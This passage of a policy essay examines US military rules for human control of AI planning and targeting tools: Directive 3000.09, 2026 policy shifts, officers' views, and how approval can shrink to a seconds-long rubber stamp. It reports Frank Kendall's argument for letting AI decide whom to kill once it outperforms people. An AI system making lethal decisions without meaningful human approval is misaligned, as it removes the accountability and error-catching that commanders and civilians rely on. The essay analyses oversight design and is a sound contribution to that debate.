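The directive allows autonomous weapons, but most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt, which seems to include jamming a radar. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

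A tool that only makes recommendations probably falls outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems, along with unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. If a battle manager picks a pair of fighters from a ranked list, the rules for the fighters' bombs still apply, but the software that produced the list plays no part in releasing them.

Semi-autonomous weapons include those whose software points out possible targets to an operator or ranks selected targets. The same ranking code could therefore fall under the directive when it is part of a weapon's controls, but not when it runs on a headquarters computer.

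This affects testing, because weapons under the directive need realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The military must also certify that the weapons' operators have the right training, and the weapons' screens must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The screen requirement addresses the kind of confusion behind the second Patriot shootdown, but the directive wouldn't require anyone to test whether a planning tool causes the same confusion.

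NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. That claim is too broad for weapons, since the directive requires rigorous tests of any AI in them. It seems correct for headquarters software, although the law of war and the rules of engagement still apply to whatever the commander orders. The department's 2020 AI principles, which the directive reprints, also hold its personnel responsible for how they use AI.

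CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for extending the directive to software that selects targets and directs weapons, because the decision to kill is now often made in that software rather than in the drone. The extended directive would cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It would not cover a tool that waits for approval, but a small change to the tool could alter that. For example, if the orchestrator in MASH sent finished plans to the aircraft as orders unless somebody objected in time, the whole chain would be selecting and engaging targets. Nothing suggests that the Air Force plans this.

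CSIS also proposes covering any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". This definition is much wider and might include a program that schedules ammunition trucks, so the narrower one seems more workable.

### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, according to Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The 2023 text therefore seems to remain in force.

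The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not mention human judgment. If the new directive relied on controllability alone, it could be enough for a person to monitor the system and correct its errors. That would be adequate for scheduling tankers but not for dropping bombs, because a strike cannot be corrected after the bomb lands.

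Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon AI memo from January "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. But in March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the January 2023 update to the directive as the most recent, and the president is unlikely to have ordered an update to a rule that had lapsed. The memo may have changed the Pentagon's priorities without changing the directive.

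Congress may define the standard itself. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the proposal would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. It would also require records of the data and logic behind each target selection.

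Such records would be valuable for planning tools too. After the strike on the school in Minab, they could have shown whether the software recommended the site and what data it used. But the bill builds on the directive, so it too may not cover software that isn't a weapon.

Allied standards differ slightly, which matters because British and Canadian crews have used the sprint tools. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for "clear human responsibility". A person can oversee a process without making any decision in it, so the British standard may require less than the American one. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the American standard as requiring that commanders and operators be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. Understanding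 would be the hardest of these when software has chosen a plan from thousands.

### Doctrine Note 25-1

The Air Force published its own guidance, *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, on 8 April 2025, the month of the first sprint. The Air Force's announcement, *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting*, describes human-machine teaming as critical and says the note encourages airmen to use AI responsibly and in line with Pentagon policy. Its examples range from drones that fly with crewed fighters to software that predicts when aircraft need maintenance.

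The note warns about biased data, weak cybersecurity and airmen who don't understand AI well enough. An appendix helps airmen decide whether an AI tool suits their work and how to use it. This is useful for a squadron choosing software, but the announcement doesn't mention a list of decisions that airmen must make themselves.

The Air Force does not seem to have replaced the note. Its doctrine site still listed the April 2025 edition in June 2026. A revision is likely, since Trump's memorandum also requires the Pentagon to update its other AI guidance to match and review that guidance every year.

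### Authority, error-catching and moral responsibility

The simplest reason to require a human is that only certain commanders have the authority to make a given decision. An Air Force battle manager may know which space-based jammer would blind a launcher's radar but lack the authority to order its use. Approval from an officer without that authority wouldn't count, even if the officer had checked the plan carefully. Col. John Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the tools should help put the options before "the right commander".

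To catch the tool's errors, a person needs information that the tool lacks, such as today's cloud cover. Catching errors doesn't require rank, and a well-informed sergeant may do it better than a general.

Moral responsibility means that someone decides an act is right and answers for it. A general might reject a plan to destroy a launcher, even if the plan contains no errors, because ceasefire talks start that afternoon or because the strike would achieve too little to justify the danger to a nearby clinic.

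Suppose a tool's validity rises until nearly every plan is sound, and a reviewer catches four-fifths of the faulty plans but also blocks one in 100 sound plans. The table shows the results of this review for 1,000 plans.

| Validity of the tool | Faulty plans stopped | Sound plans stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 240 | 7 |
| 97% | 24 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.8 | 10 |

The reviewer is clearly worth having with the 70 percent tool. With the 99.9 percent tool, the reviewer blocks about 12 sound plans for every faulty one, so review is worthwhile only if a faulty plan does more than 12 times as much harm as losing a sound one. That could well be true near a clinic but would rarely be true for a tanker.

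The table doesn't change the other two reasons for requiring a human. The battle manager still lacks the authority to order the use of the space jammer, and someone still has to decide whether to risk harming the clinic. Leaders may choose to delegate more authority to users of a reliable tool, but users don't gain it automatically when the tool scores well.

If software makes fewer deadly mistakes than people do, a commander who refuses to use it may be morally responsible for the deaths it would have prevented.

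### Claude, Zall and Kendall

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude gave The War Zone two reasons for keeping a person involved. The first is to check plans "for the foreseeable future," a job that might end. The second is that a person needs to decide "at some point along the decision pathway" that the action is right, and Claude put no end date on that need.

Claude's position is persuasive because validity measures only whether a plan would serve the commander's aims, not whether those aims still make sense at 14:30, after the news has changed. Its weak point is the phrase "at some point", because a general who decides in the morning to protect transport aircraft has made a real decision but has hardly decided whether to drop bombs 300 metres from a clinic.

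Col. Jonathan Zall says in Breaking Defense that AI frees operators for high-level decisions "that require moral judgement". The article describes the goal as an AI staff officer that drafts plans, not an AI commander that orders lethal force. Zall's point is a strong argument for automating routine work, because a crew busy with fuel calculations has little attention left for moral decisions.

The benefit Zall describes depends on the crew spending the saved time on judgment. If the crew fills that time with extra taskings, as the MASH crews did, the clinic may get less thought than before. A commander who wants the benefit would have to leave some of the extra capacity unused.

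The tools also make some of the judgments that Zall would keep for people. In the launcher case, the first tool has already ruled out large warheads and allowed small ones near the clinic. A battle manager who receives only the final list might never learn that the choice involved a moral question.

Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who ordered the work that led to the model, goes furthest in favor of delegating decisions to AI. *'Let the AI do it'* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he told a Mitchell Institute event in July that once AI does "a better job of deciding who to kill" than a person, the military should "let the AI do it". He noted that human operators aren't perfect either.

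The best argument for letting software decide who is a fighter is that fewer civilians might be killed by mistake. If people wrongly identify a civilian as a fighter in 5 of 100 cases and software does so in 2, keeping the decision with people means 30 more wrong identifications over 1,000 cases. It would be hard to justify the resulting deaths to the families by saying that a human should decide.

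The case for letting software choose targets depends on evidence that it chooses better than people do. The comparison has to include people using the software, since they may do better than either people or software alone. It also has to include civilians who look like targets, and someone has to establish afterwards who was killed. The DASH 3 validity figures don't provide this evidence, because a tactically sound plan can still target the wrong person.

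Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, disagrees with Kendall more directly than Claude does. In AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), a panel discussion from February, Helfrich called it a red line that "the decision to use lethal force will be made by a human". He did not name a level of performance that would change this. Claude's position could be compatible with Kendall's if a person decided beforehand where and when to let the AI act, but Helfrich's probably could not.

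Helfrich's rule is stricter than the directive, which lets weapons select targets by themselves after a review. It is also easier to apply under pressure, because nobody has to argue about whether the latest software has passed the test. The rule is a disadvantage when the software is better than a person or when a person can't react in time.

### Approval in seconds

A person who approves a plan in five seconds may contribute nothing to the decision beyond a signature. If checking a plan takes two minutes, as assumed earlier, one battle manager can properly review 30 plans an hour. If the software sends 300 an hour, the manager has 12 seconds for each. The Air Force could then truthfully say that a human approved every plan, even though nobody had properly checked most of them.

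When an officer approves a decision without a fair chance to judge it, the approval still satisfies the requirement for authority if the right officer gives it. But it does very little to catch errors, and its moral value is doubtful because the officer can be blamed for the result of a decision they could not properly assess.

A fast approval can still be a considered one. A commander who has watched a launcher for an hour and already decided what would justify a strike can make a considered decision in five seconds, but someone who first sees the launcher on the approval screen can't.

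One practical test is whether the approver can explain the plan. Shannon Pallone, who manages command and control programmes for the Space Force, told the AFA panel that her team had to remove the automation from one system because battle managers couldn't tell why it gave its answers. They needed to be able to tell a boss why they recommended a plan. Once they understood the factors involved, the automation could return.

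Helfrich described the opposite change in pilots who tried out controls for autonomous drones. They first asked for more and more information, then wanted less as they got used to the aircraft. That is sensible if they learned which details don't matter, but a simpler screen also gives them fewer ways to notice that a drone is doing something wrong.

The main reply to the objection is that people can set limits beforehand, when they have time to think. The directive already requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and to stop or ask the operator if it can't. A commander might spend half an hour in the morning deciding which radars the force may jam, where, for how long and at what power. The commander would probably exercise more judgment in that half hour than in making 150 approvals of 12 seconds each, which would take just as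 long.

Limits set in advance work well for things people can state exactly, such as a frequency band or a minimum fuel reserve. They work much less well when a decision requires weighing one thing against another. For example, the law of war prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody can make that judgment in the morning for a launcher that appears beside a clinic at 14:00, because both the harm and the advantage depend on what is happening then.

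Limits also cover only what somebody thought of. If the commander forbids strikes within 500 metres of a hospital but the database lists the hospital as a warehouse, the software will follow the rule and still hit the hospital. A series of permitted acts can also add up to something the commander never intended. For example, 50 bursts of jamming near a border in one night may look like the start of an invasion, even though a single burst may pass unnoticed. Limits should therefore include an expiry time and a cap on the total number of actions, and the software should need a human's approval to continue past either.

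### Five decisions from one plan

The invented plan for fighter pair A includes most types of decision a battle manager faces. The pair's landing at a second airfield is only a diversion, so the list below adds a longer move to a new base.

The person's role in each decision should depend partly on whether the action can kill, whether it can be undone, how much time there is, and whether the answer is easier to check than to find. Lethal and irreversible actions call for human approval. When time is short, it is better to set limits in advance, and people can supervise more effectively when answers are easy to check.

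| Decision | Can it kill? | Can someone undo it? | Time available | Easy to check? | Person's role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasking a sensor | Very unlikely | Usually | Seconds to hours | Yes | Set limits in advance |
| Rerouting a tanker | If aircraft run out of fuel | For a while | Minutes | Yes | Supervise |
| Jamming a radar | Indirectly | Mostly | Seconds to minutes | No | Set limits in advance and supervise |
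| Re-basing aircraft | Indirectly | Slowly | Hours to days | No | Approve |
| Striking near civilians | Yes | No | Minutes in this case | Only partly | Approve |

Software could task a sensor, such as by pointing a camera at a launcher, without human approval if the sensor and area are on a permitted list. If it points the camera at the wrong road, someone can turn it back. The main loss is whatever the camera would otherwise have seen, so the list should leave out sensors needed for the most important surveillance.

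Officers would reasonably disagree about whether a person must approve the use of sensors that reveal themselves. A radar gives away its position when it transmits, and a drone may have to fly where the enemy can shoot it down. Pallone said the Space Force is comfortable automating checks on a satellite's health but much less comfortable automating decisions to manoeuvre it, because a collision can leave debris in orbit for a very long time. Software might therefore turn a satellite's camera, while a person approves any change of orbit.

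Rerouting a tanker suits human supervision because a mistake does little harm if somebody notices it quickly. A tanker that flies the wrong way for ten minutes at 800 km/h is about 130 km off course and needs another ten minutes to get back. This 20-minute delay does no harm if the fighters can wait 40 minutes, but it may lead to the loss of an aircraft if they can wait only 15.

The software should show how long the supervisor has to cancel a change, and ask for approval when that time is short. It could also have a firm limit, such as never leaving a fighter without enough fuel to reach a runway. Some officers would want to approve every change when tankers are scarce, because giving a tanker to one crew takes it from another. Others would let the software follow the commander's priorities and would step in themselves only when two crews have an equal claim.

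**Jamming a radar.** The launcher's radar may threaten the transport within seconds of switching on, leaving no time to discuss whether to jam it. The commander can decide beforehand which bands the force may jam, in what area and between what times, for example 15:00 to 15:20. A person should then monitor the jamming and be able to stop it, since it can disrupt civilian aircraft or friendly radios in ways that are hard to predict.

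Switching off the jammer ends most of the effect, but the enemy may have learned how the jamming works. The hardest disagreement would be over the first use of jamming in a crisis, before anyone has fired. Many commanders would want to approve that personally because the other side might take it for the start of an attack. Few officers would make an aircrew ask permission to jam a missile already flying towards them.

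A commander should approve any move of aircraft to a new base, even though moving a squadron kills nobody directly and may look like a good job for software. The aircraft need fuel, weapons, spare parts and mechanics at the new base, and undoing the move could take days. Too many aircraft on one airfield also make an attractive target, and the host country may object. These factors are hard to check quickly, but the commander usually has hours to do it.

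A sudden diversion is different because the crew has little time. If a storm closes the runway while the fighters are in the air, the crew has minutes to find another, and a list of approved alternatives is better than trying to reach the general who can approve one. Officers might disagree about what to do when a one-night diversion turns into a week. A sensible rule would be to treat the aircraft as re-based after a day and require a commander's approval for them to stay.

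**Striking a target near civilians.** The strike on the launcher is lethal and irreversible, so a person with the authority to order it should approve it. A battle manager can quickly check the bombs' range and size. It is much harder to establish whether patients are standing outside the clinic, and that may change between the first look and the strike.

The commander can gain time by approving the reversible parts first. Suppose the fighters must leave at 14:15 to strike the launcher at 14:35. They can take off while the staff checks the clinic, because they can still turn back. The drone looks again at 14:28, which leaves up to seven minutes for the final decision. If the commander isn't satisfied by 14:35, the fighters can hold, since the transport doesn't come within range until 15:10. The transport could also turn around, which would make the strike unnecessary.

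Software could have more freedom to stop this strike than to start it. If the drone's camera shows people near the launcher, the program could signal the fighters to hold without waiting for approval. A false alarm would delay the strike by a few minutes, whereas a missed warning could lead to many deaths. Kendall's argument is strongest here, because software that spots civilians better than people do would save lives without choosing anyone to kill.

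Officers would disagree most if the launcher were about to fire at a crowded base, because waiting would be dangerous and the acceptance threshold would fall. Some would let software order the strike within limits set in advance, especially if it had a long record of correct identifications. Others would keep to Helfrich's red line and rely on missile defence to protect the base while a person decides. Both views are defensible, but an officer who favours automatic strikes should be able to say how often the software has mistaken something else for a launcher.

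These decisions may reach the commander as a single plan with one approval button. Pressing it would settle the decisions about the clinic, the tanker and the jammer at once, and the tanker's fuel figures could distract the commander from the clinic. The screen should therefore require separate approval for the strike. It should also name the officer with authority over each part, since a general who can order the bombing may lack the authority to order the jamming.
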